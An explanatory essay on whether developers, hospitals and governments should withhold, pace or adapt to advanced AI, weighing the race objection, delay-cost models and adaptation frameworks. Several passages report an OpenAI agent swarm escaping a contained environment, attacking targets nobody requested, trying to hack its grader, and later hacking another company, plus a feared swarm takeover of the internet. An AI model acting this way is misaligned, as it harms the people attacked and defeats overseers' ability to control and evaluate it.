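# Withdrawing from advanced AI or adapting institutions to it: the arguments, the race objection and the evidence

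## The choices: withdraw, slow down, or adapt

Companies decide whether to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them, organisations such as hospitals and ministries decide whether to use them, and governments decide whether to allow this. People who worry about the results disagree over what to do. Some urge companies, users and governments to slow the development and use of these systems, withhold them or refuse them. Others expect the systems to arrive regardless of who refuses them, and would rather change laws, organisations and defences to limit the damage. The usual objection to holding back is that competitors will carry on, so those who hold back lose influence without reducing the danger.

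### One hospital's decision

Hundreds of hospitals in the United States adopted the Epic Sepsis Model to get early warning of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly. The model is a proprietary score built into a widely used electronic health record. When researchers tested it on patients at one academic medical centre, it missed 67% of those with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software*, a regulatory-science article. Its area under the curve (the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it) was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 reported earlier. Neither the manufacturer nor the hospitals had any duty to respond to the published result by a set date. The manufacturer later replaced the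 model with a version that better distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it, though its performance varies between institutions.

Even a well-tested alarm can behave differently when conditions change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. A hospital that had planned its nurses' time around the earlier rate would have had alerts for more than twice the share of its patients.

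A hospital offered such a tool by a vendor can decline it, wait, or adopt it with a plan for turning it off. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other systems still rule out some uses of AI. Denver Health lets other hospitals and vendors find the failures first because it can't absorb many of its own, a policy its associate chief of AI explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Denver Health is avoiding the AI ‘bleeding edge’*. It still adopts AI, and its deployments grew by roughly 20% in a single quarter. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) describes how Parkview Health and others design the off switch before a tool launches.

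Or a hospital can adapt its operations to the tool. In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care gave the example of software that reads echocardiograms. Before launching it, he wants to know how many more cardiologists the hospital would need to handle the extra findings.

### From a sepsis score to a frontier model

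Most of the argument over withdrawal concerns systems that do many jobs, unlike a sepsis score, which does one. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains one. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools, creating files and acting on the web. *Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build better AI, which then helps to build its own successor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and had sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026.

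In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term *loss of control* for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. That summer a swarm of agents from the developer OpenAI broke out of a contained environment, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, said OpenAI had "effectively lost control of its technology". The episode did little economic damage and ended in a postmortem, which suggests that a path back existed, so it probably came close to loss of control without meeting the report's stricter definition.

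### Where an actor can hold back

Withdrawal means declining to build, release, sell or use an AI system, temporarily or permanently. It can happen at training, release or use, and developers, adopting organisations and states differ in their ability to withdraw at each stage.

Restraint at the training stage keeps a capability from existing, at least in that actor's hands. The standard example for a developer is Anthropic's public commitment, made in 2023 and included in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. A state can impose such a limit on everyone under its law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Hospitals rarely face this choice, but some build tools, and Denver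 Health's refusal to take on very costly development is a modest example of restraint at this stage.

The choice at release is who gets access to the finished model. A developer can widen access in stages, or keep the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests and cut off abusers. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but it cannot recall them afterward. Release can therefore be irreversible, while decisions about use can usually be reversed. States can require tests before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would examine frontier models at this point, and a government could give such a body legal force.

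Adopting organisations have most of their influence over AI when deciding how to use it. States also restrict use. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain uses outright, including social scoring. Developers are users too. A company that keeps a dangerous model off the market but uses it to help develop the next one has restricted only its release, which does not address concerns about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's current policy requires its published risk reports to cover unreleased models that the company deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

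### For good, for a time, or more slowly

Permanent withdrawal is rare. Most actors who hold back do so conditionally, and the condition matters more than the word "pause". Anthropic's older commitment depended on its own safeguards, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also ties delay to its competitors. The company promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, and it has yet to match their precautions. Anthropic makes no advance promise to wait in the case most people picture, a close race against rivals who may not be careful. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,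 an outside analysis by a research centre on AI governance, defends the change on balance, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep.

*Pacing* is milder than any of this. It means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that training would continue. Developers would take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within days.

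*Adaptation* means changing laws, defences, organisations or habits rather than the technology itself. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They borrow the distinction from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from preparing for a hotter world.

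*Adoption* means putting a system to use, and people often confuse it with adaptation. Among US health systems, 27% pay for commercial AI licences, three times the rate across the economy, according to Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*. That figure measures adoption, not whether the hospitals changed anything besides their software. At Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, staff built an AI tool that goes back over a year of MRI scans and flags possible neurological disease. It flags many patients, more than the small team can see, so adoption there has outpaced adaptation.

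The reverse happens too. A firm that uses no AI adapts when it trains staff to spot phishing emails that AI wrote. A single doctor can also adapt by changing a habit. ChatGPT gave Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, several convincing references to studies that did not exist, and he now opens every reference and reads at least the abstract.

Not every adaptation works. Hospitals prefer to keep a "human in the loop" to check the software, but Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine thinks this safeguard is unsustainable because people are terrible at monitoring algorithms and there aren't enough staff to do it.

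An actor can slow down and adapt at the same time. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on development and release. The two are linked through the *adaptation window*, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Staged release lengthens this window, but the extra time helps little unless people use it to prepare, for example by patching software or hiring cardiologists.

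### The Collingridge dilemma

All these choices face a timing problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. With the sepsis score, for example, there was little evidence before launch besides the reported accuracy, and when independent figures arrived, hundreds of hospitals already had the score in their records system.

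Bengio and colleagues describe an AI version of Collingridge's dilemma, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Laws also change slowly, which makes the dilemma worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with what legal scholars call the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology (distinct from pacing the frontier). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

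Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks; it would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that researchers can now learn enough from the models to make extra time worth having. But restraining AI has also become expensive. Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a decision that hurt a few companies commercially would affect the whole economy.

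Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved. He favoured forms of control that can change as evidence comes in. An off switch that engineers design before launch is a small example, because it makes it easier to change course later. Denver Health addresses the other half of the dilemma, the lack of early evidence, by letting evidence accumulate elsewhere. That works for Denver Health only because others go first, and if every hospital waited, none would learn anything.

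### The race objection

Holding back may buy time and information for the actor who does it. The race objection is that it buys little for anyone else. In numbered form:

1. If one actor withdraws, others will continue.
2. Those others will be less careful.
3. The withdrawing actor will lose its influence over how the technology develops.
4. So withdrawal does not lower the risk, and may raise it.

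Anthropic made nearly the same argument when it revised its policy. It said that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong mitigations, the least careful companies would set the pace for the whole field, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety work. Anthropic has kept the passage in later versions of the policy.

The first three premises are empirical claims about what people will do, so evidence can count for or against each. The fourth is meant to follow from them, but as stated it doesn't. Suppose a leading developer stops and its rivals, as careless as before, reach the same capability a year later than they otherwise would have. All three premises hold, yet defenders have gained a year. The conclusion also requires that *replacement* (others taking over the work, sales or influence that the withdrawing actor gives up) and the actor's lost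 influence together add at least as much danger as the withdrawal and any delay remove.

The premises are less secure than their familiarity suggests. In support of the first, Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if the technology is possible, somebody will sooner or later invent it. That is a decent reason to doubt an indefinite pause, but it gives little indication of how soon the invention would come, which is what matters for a temporary pause. Anthropic's version is a forecast, since the company conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

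The second premise has to be checked separately for each rival. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. A published framework is weak evidence that a company is careful in practice, but it is some reason not to assume that every rival is reckless.

The best testimony for the third comes from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the answer. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, but admits that leading also speeds up the field, which worries him.

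The strength of the objection also depends on who is withdrawing. A hospital that turns down an unreliable sepsis alarm spares its own patients the false alerts whatever other hospitals decide, though it may give up some benefits. The objection applies more strongly to developers and states, because the harms they fear can come from anybody's system. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Analysts at Chatham House, a British think tank, had warned in 2023 that assuming there is a race leaves little room to ask whether it is worth winning. They also warned that states in a hurry may side-step their own ethical principles, so if the analysts are right, belief in premise 1 helps to make it true.

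The race objection doesn't apply to people who refuse to build or use a system because they think taking part would be wrong, since their reason doesn't depend on a prediction about what rivals will do.

For everybody else, much depends on premise 1. A *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once, is an attempt to make that premise false. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In such a *race condition*, each competitor gains by moving faster, though all may lose if all do. An actor in that position can, without contradiction, refuse to stop alone and ask to be stopped along with the rest. Anthropic takes roughly this position in its policy. It declines to follow its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but urges that third parties govern all the relevant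 frontier developers.

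## The case for slowing down or refusing

The race objection is about whether holding back would work. People who want to hold back also have to explain what it would achieve, and they make four main arguments. Safety research needs time that fast progress takes away. Some harms are permanent, so it is worth waiting while people are still learning about them. Nobody should contribute work, money or data to a harmful project. Refusing can change what other people consider acceptable. An open letter may combine several of these arguments, but each can fail separately, and they lead to different recommendations. A researcher who only wants time for safety work would resume building once it was done, while one who objects to the project itself might never resume.

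### Time for safety research

In March 2023 an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not, according to The Indian Express. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, but no leading developer paused.

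Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the ethics of AI and language technology, objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical threats and ignored the harm people were already doing with AI. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour. They were right that a pause in training larger models wouldn't address existing harms, because it would leave every current model on sale. But the future threats could still be real, and a person could consistently want both the pause and stricter rules for existing products.

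Amodei had a different complaint. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

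The weakness of the 2023 models better explains why experiments had to wait than why rules did. Governments can train inspectors and agree on who may halt a training run without having a dangerous model to study. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose central complaint is that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier development deliberately. Some work on those tools could have started in 2023. But rules written for GPT-4 would probably not have covered swarms of agents, so Amodei isn't entirely wrong here either.

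He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from concern about rivals and how much from the value he sees in the technology.

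In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a reason to pause late. He divides safety work into phases. Work advances at a moderate pace until someone has a system with general human-level abilities. Researchers can then study that system directly, and for some weeks or months they learn very quickly. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year, until the tractable problems run out. If this is right, a month's delay just after the system exists improves safety more than a month's delay earlier, and in some of his scenarios it is best to hurry through the earlier stage.

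The phases are assumptions rather than measurements. They also depend on an undeployed system being safe to study, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, before any release. A late pause would also require developers to stop when they have the most to gain by continuing, which is a good reason to build the means of stopping in advance.

How long a pause needs to be depends on the plan for using it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the main use should be alignment research on real systems, much of it done by AI. Others think such research is hopeless, or too likely to produce new capabilities, and some of them would rather enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith doubts that restraint could last for decades, so he thinks a plan that can use a few years well has a better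 chance.

### What a year's delay costs

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Bostrom hopes it would cure disease and ageing. If it did, delaying it would mean many preventable deaths, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

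In a simplified case, a safe superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once, and an unsafe one would kill everybody. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so roughly 0.75% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. Counting only those people, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

The exact threshold is slightly lower, because the people who die waiting would have been saved only if the launch succeeded. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe today, *d* the yearly death rate, and *c* the cut in risk that a year of safety work achieves. An immediate launch saves an expected share 1 − *p* of the population. A launch a year later saves (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*). Waiting is better when

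*c* > *d*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *d*).

If the risk is 20%, waiting a year has to lower it by about 0.6 percentage points to break even. Waiting saves about 31 million more people in expectation if the risk falls to 19%, but loses about 8 million if it falls only to 19.5%.

Carlsmith thinks delay can meet this standard quite easily for years, though maybe not for decades. But each further year has to meet it again. Suppose the risk is 1% and safety work removes a tenth of it annually. Another year of delay would then reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points but bring a loss of about 0.75 points, so by this measure it isn't worthwhile. Carlsmith criticises advocates of restraint who would hold back even at risks of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling.

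Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is what they could expect if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, for any risk below 97%. "Never" is an easy alternative to beat, however, so he also lets people wait while safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. These are the best delays he finds:

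| Remaining risk removed per year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research moves fast, it justifies only a short delay because the work is soon done, and if it moves very slowly, it usually justifies no delay because waiting achieves so little. The argument from time therefore depends on the research being productive, and someone who thinks alignment work is making no progress can't use that argument to justify a short pause.

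The answers also depend heavily on the cost that Bostrom assigns to waiting. In his model the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If that work removes 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the launch should go ahead at a 19% chance of killing everyone.

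But a constant death rate of 1 in 40 is 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75%. It gets the average lifespan right but has too many people die early. At 0.75%, the acceptable risk drops from 19% to 6%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter, because people alive today would age during the wait and die at a higher rate. The results also depend on how much future years of life are valued. If they count for 3% less each year, the recommendation for a 50% risk that research cannot reduce changes from "launch now" to "never launch".

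This calculation leaves out people who aren't born yet. Extinction would deprive them of everything, while a year's delay harms them very little unless another disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends humanity in the meantime. Carlsmith puts that background risk at about 0.1% a year. If it replaces the death rate in the simplified case, a year's delay at a 20% risk has to remove only 0.08 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, instead of 0.6. If safety work keeps removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, and a safe superintelligence would end the background risk, it is worth waiting until the risk is just under 1%, which takes about 29 years. Steady progress for that long is unlikely, so this figure is better read as an illustration of how much counting future people changes the answer than as a recommended delay.

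Even then, the acceptable risk isn't zero. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Delay would be much less appealing if the world became more dangerous during the wait, for instance because weaker AI helped people make bioweapons. A background risk of 1% a year would justify accepting a higher deployment risk than ordinary deaths would.

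Bostrom acknowledges that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and his earlier work showed that very long delays could in theory be worthwhile for their sake. When readers objected in the comments, he replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrower view all things considered, but he defended studying it partly because voters and governments put little weight on people who don't yet exist. One commenter answered that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

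In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's choice of what to publish first irresponsible. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000, and he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient decides about their own operation, whereas a developer would be deciding for everyone, including people who would refuse. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests also differ, since the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

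### Harms that cannot be undone

Launching an AI system may be irreversible, so it can be worth waiting if people might learn something in the meantime that would change the decision. In one version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows how risky the system is, and researchers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it doesn't. This works better than any fixed delay, but only if the people in charge base the decision on the test results.

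By that standard, a six-month pause is crude, and a pause with conditions for ending it is better. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, another Future of Life Institute letter, was published in October 2025 with signatories including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control, and when the public strongly supports it. The requirement for public support is close to the consent that Haggstrom asks for.

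The first may be too strict. Carlsmith warns that anyone who demands formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus ignores the continuing losses from waiting. The risk might fall far enough to justify a launch while scientists were still arguing over whether it was 0.5% or 5%. But if they disagree by a factor of ten, nobody knows that the risk has fallen far enough.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to immediately bar each company from building or deploying anything more capable than its most advanced current system, and to bar AI systems that direct AI research autonomously, according to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*. Their single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is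 that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

The plaintiffs warn of a permanent loss of control and quote the industry's own leaders in support. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports, for example, that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The incidents in the complaint are much smaller. Agents allegedly got into a government health database and state vote-count data. The plaintiffs therefore face the Collingridge dilemma, because they have to persuade a judge to prevent an irreversible harm using evidence of reversible ones.

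They may also be told that a court is the wrong place to seek limits on AI. A resident of Hawaii had earlier asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate adequate safety measures. He had first tried the state legislature, where his proposals failed early. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, he wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion piece for Scientific American. Florida has asked for a narrower order, which would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

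Waiting also does permanent harm, since nobody can bring back those who die in the meantime. Bostrom describes how a short moratorium could turn into a ban in all but name, because whoever is in charge always has a reason to wait another year. Still, a later government can reverse a ban, unlike extinction. This difference is a reason to lean towards delay if the estimates are uncertain in both directions.

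### Refusing to take part

Dependence on a technology can be hard to reverse too, even when no one's survival is at stake. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and colleagues compare the spread of AI in universities to that of tobacco, combustion engines and social media. They write that scientists now regret their involvement in those episodes, or their apathy. In June 2025 they had published an open letter asking universities to rethink their uncritical adoption of AI. They also complain that employers don't treat rejecting AI in teaching and research as a valid position.

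Much of the case for refusing AI is about complicity. This argument applies to a lecturer who keeps chatbots out of a course, even though doing so doesn't slow frontier AI development. Guest and colleagues think universities exist to protect critical thinking and expertise, and that they fail at this when they help technology companies with their marketing.

Some employees of AI developers have resigned over safety concerns. Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic because he believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, The Indian Express reported. Leike's complaint was about how OpenAI behaved, and he now works at Anthropic, which builds the same kind of system. Anyone who refuses to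 be complicit therefore has to specify whether they object to a particular company, frontier AI as a whole, or any use of the products.

Carlsmith includes complicity among the reasons a developer might drop out of the race. The developer may decide that being the one to destroy humanity is unacceptable, even if somebody else is going to do it anyway. The race objection doesn't defeat this reason, but unlike the arguments from time and irreversibility, it requires the premise that the work is wrong and not merely risky.

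Haggstrom's demand for consent helps supply that premise. A surgeon may not operate on someone who has refused, however good the odds, and a developer who gambles with everyone's life is doing something similar. Carlsmith argues more moderately that a company whose product might kill everybody should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. On that view, it is wrong to go ahead without a safety case, but an engineer could take part in good conscience once one existed.

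The argument is weaker the further someone is from the harm. An engineer who trains frontier models contributes far more than a teacher who uses one to draft a quiz, and it isn't clear where contribution becomes complicity. The argument also has little force for people who judge actions only by their results, because for them the value of leaving depends partly on who replaces the person who leaves.

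### Refusal as a signal

Refusal might also work by influencing the people who see it. Two of Carlsmith's other reasons for dropping out are of this kind. A developer may hope to reduce the pressure on others to race, or may want to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow.

*Pacing the Frontier* is the best recent example of a public signal, although it isn't a refusal. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. People have common knowledge when they agree and also know that the others agree. An engineer who wanted a slower pace might have kept quiet, thinking that few colleagues felt the same. That is harder to believe now that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI have signed.

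OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). But OpenAI had disclosed only the week before that its models had escaped and hacked another company, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the letter.

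The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires this wording and the decision not to spell out the full threat, because these choices let people with different views sign. They also make it harder to tell what a signature means. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Resigning is better evidence of conviction than signing, because it means giving up a salary.

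Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) applies a similar test to Amodei. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also doubts the first step of Amodei's plan, which would give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access at each frontier company. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. The criticism is fair as long as the scheme is voluntary. But Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies, and has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

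Signals can also backfire. Bostrom points out that if a call for a pause is ignored and no catastrophe follows, the next warning will be harder to take seriously. Such calls may also lead companies to unite in playing down the risk, though they can bring in money for safety research as a more acceptable alternative to pausing. The 2023 letter is a partial test of these effects. Nobody paused, no catastrophe came, and critics began calling the people who had warned of the risk "doomers". Three years later, more than 1,200 people in the industry signed a milder version after seeing new reasons to do so in their own companies' models.

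## The case for adapting institutions

Those who favour adaptation accept the first premise of the race objection, that many people will continue to build or use AI. They ask how to make a capability do less damage once it has spread. A hospital that fixes the security flaws in its network is safer whatever OpenAI does next, and unlike restraint, this doesn't depend on others holding back. But it takes time, money and managers who act on warnings, and the hospital may be short of all three.

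### From a capability to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues break the path to harm into five stages. Somebody develops a capability, and it spreads to users, which they call diffusion. Somebody then uses it in a way that could do harm, on purpose or by accident. If harm results, they call the first damage the initial harm and everything that follows from it the impact. Limits on AI act on development and diffusion. Adaptation acts later: *avoidance* makes harmful use harder or less attractive, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage when it does. For AI that finds flaws in software, the chain might run like this:

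| Stage | What happens | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that finds flaws and writes attacks on them | Decline to train it, or train it to refuse attackers |
| Diffusion | The model reaches the public | Release it in stages, or keep the weights private |
| Use | A criminal group points it at a hospital | Avoidance: prosecute across borders, detect intruders early |
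| Initial harm | The group gets in and shuts down the records system | Defence: find and patch the flaws first, share warnings |
| Impact | Surgeons postpone operations and patients die | Remedy: spare systems, rehearsed repairs, compensation |

The scheme classifies a measure by where it takes effect, which may differ from when it happens. Courts punish hackers after the harm, but the threat of punishment discourages the next attempt, so punishment counts as avoidance. The scheme is mainly useful for finding gaps. For example, a hospital with excellent network security has a defence, but it lacks a remedy if it has no way to work on paper.

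Someone has to choose these measures and keep them up to date. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. The results inform the next round. They use *resilience* to mean a society's capacity to keep running this cycle. The first step can begin before a model exists, because a government can require companies to report large training runs. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested early in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. The third step can be very slow even when the first two are complete. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

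Road safety is a more encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the framework's authors, describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. None of this required banning cars or building slower ones. But by then people had been dying on the roads for decades, and cars were not improving as quickly as AI is now.

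### Why control weakens as developers multiply

Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on AI to become less effective, largely because training gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by one estimate. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator trying to control every model at that level would have started with a few companies and eventually had to inspect small firms, or even individuals.

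Safeguards on the models themselves have similar problems. Some developers leave them out, and anyone who has a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Weights also leak, as when Meta's Llama model ended up on the open internet a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), explains why this problem gets worse with time. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so a government can track the most advanced AI by monitoring a few enormous computing clusters. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. The ability to help a novice attack the power grid is one such level, and after a couple of years an AI that has it may run on a gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with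 enrichment plants, but they would end up checking people's gardens, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation window, which she calls the "adaptation buffer". While only a few companies have a capability, everybody else can learn what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Companies can lengthen the window by delaying the spread of the capability, for instance by keeping new models private, and Toner supports such delays. Evaluators can also lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. In early 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the window for that capability had already opened.

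She therefore disagrees less with people who want to restrict access than the title suggests. She favours restriction as a way to gain a year or two but objects to it as a permanent plan, and she suspects that many advocates of "nonproliferation" want only a temporary restriction too.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more worried about how restriction would affect everybody else. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms must first build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. This argument doesn't cover misuse, since criminals can use AI to attack people without taking those steps, although critics sometimes misread it as a claim that AI is safe. On misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan argue separately that defenders can gain as much from a capability as attackers do if society invests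 in resilience.

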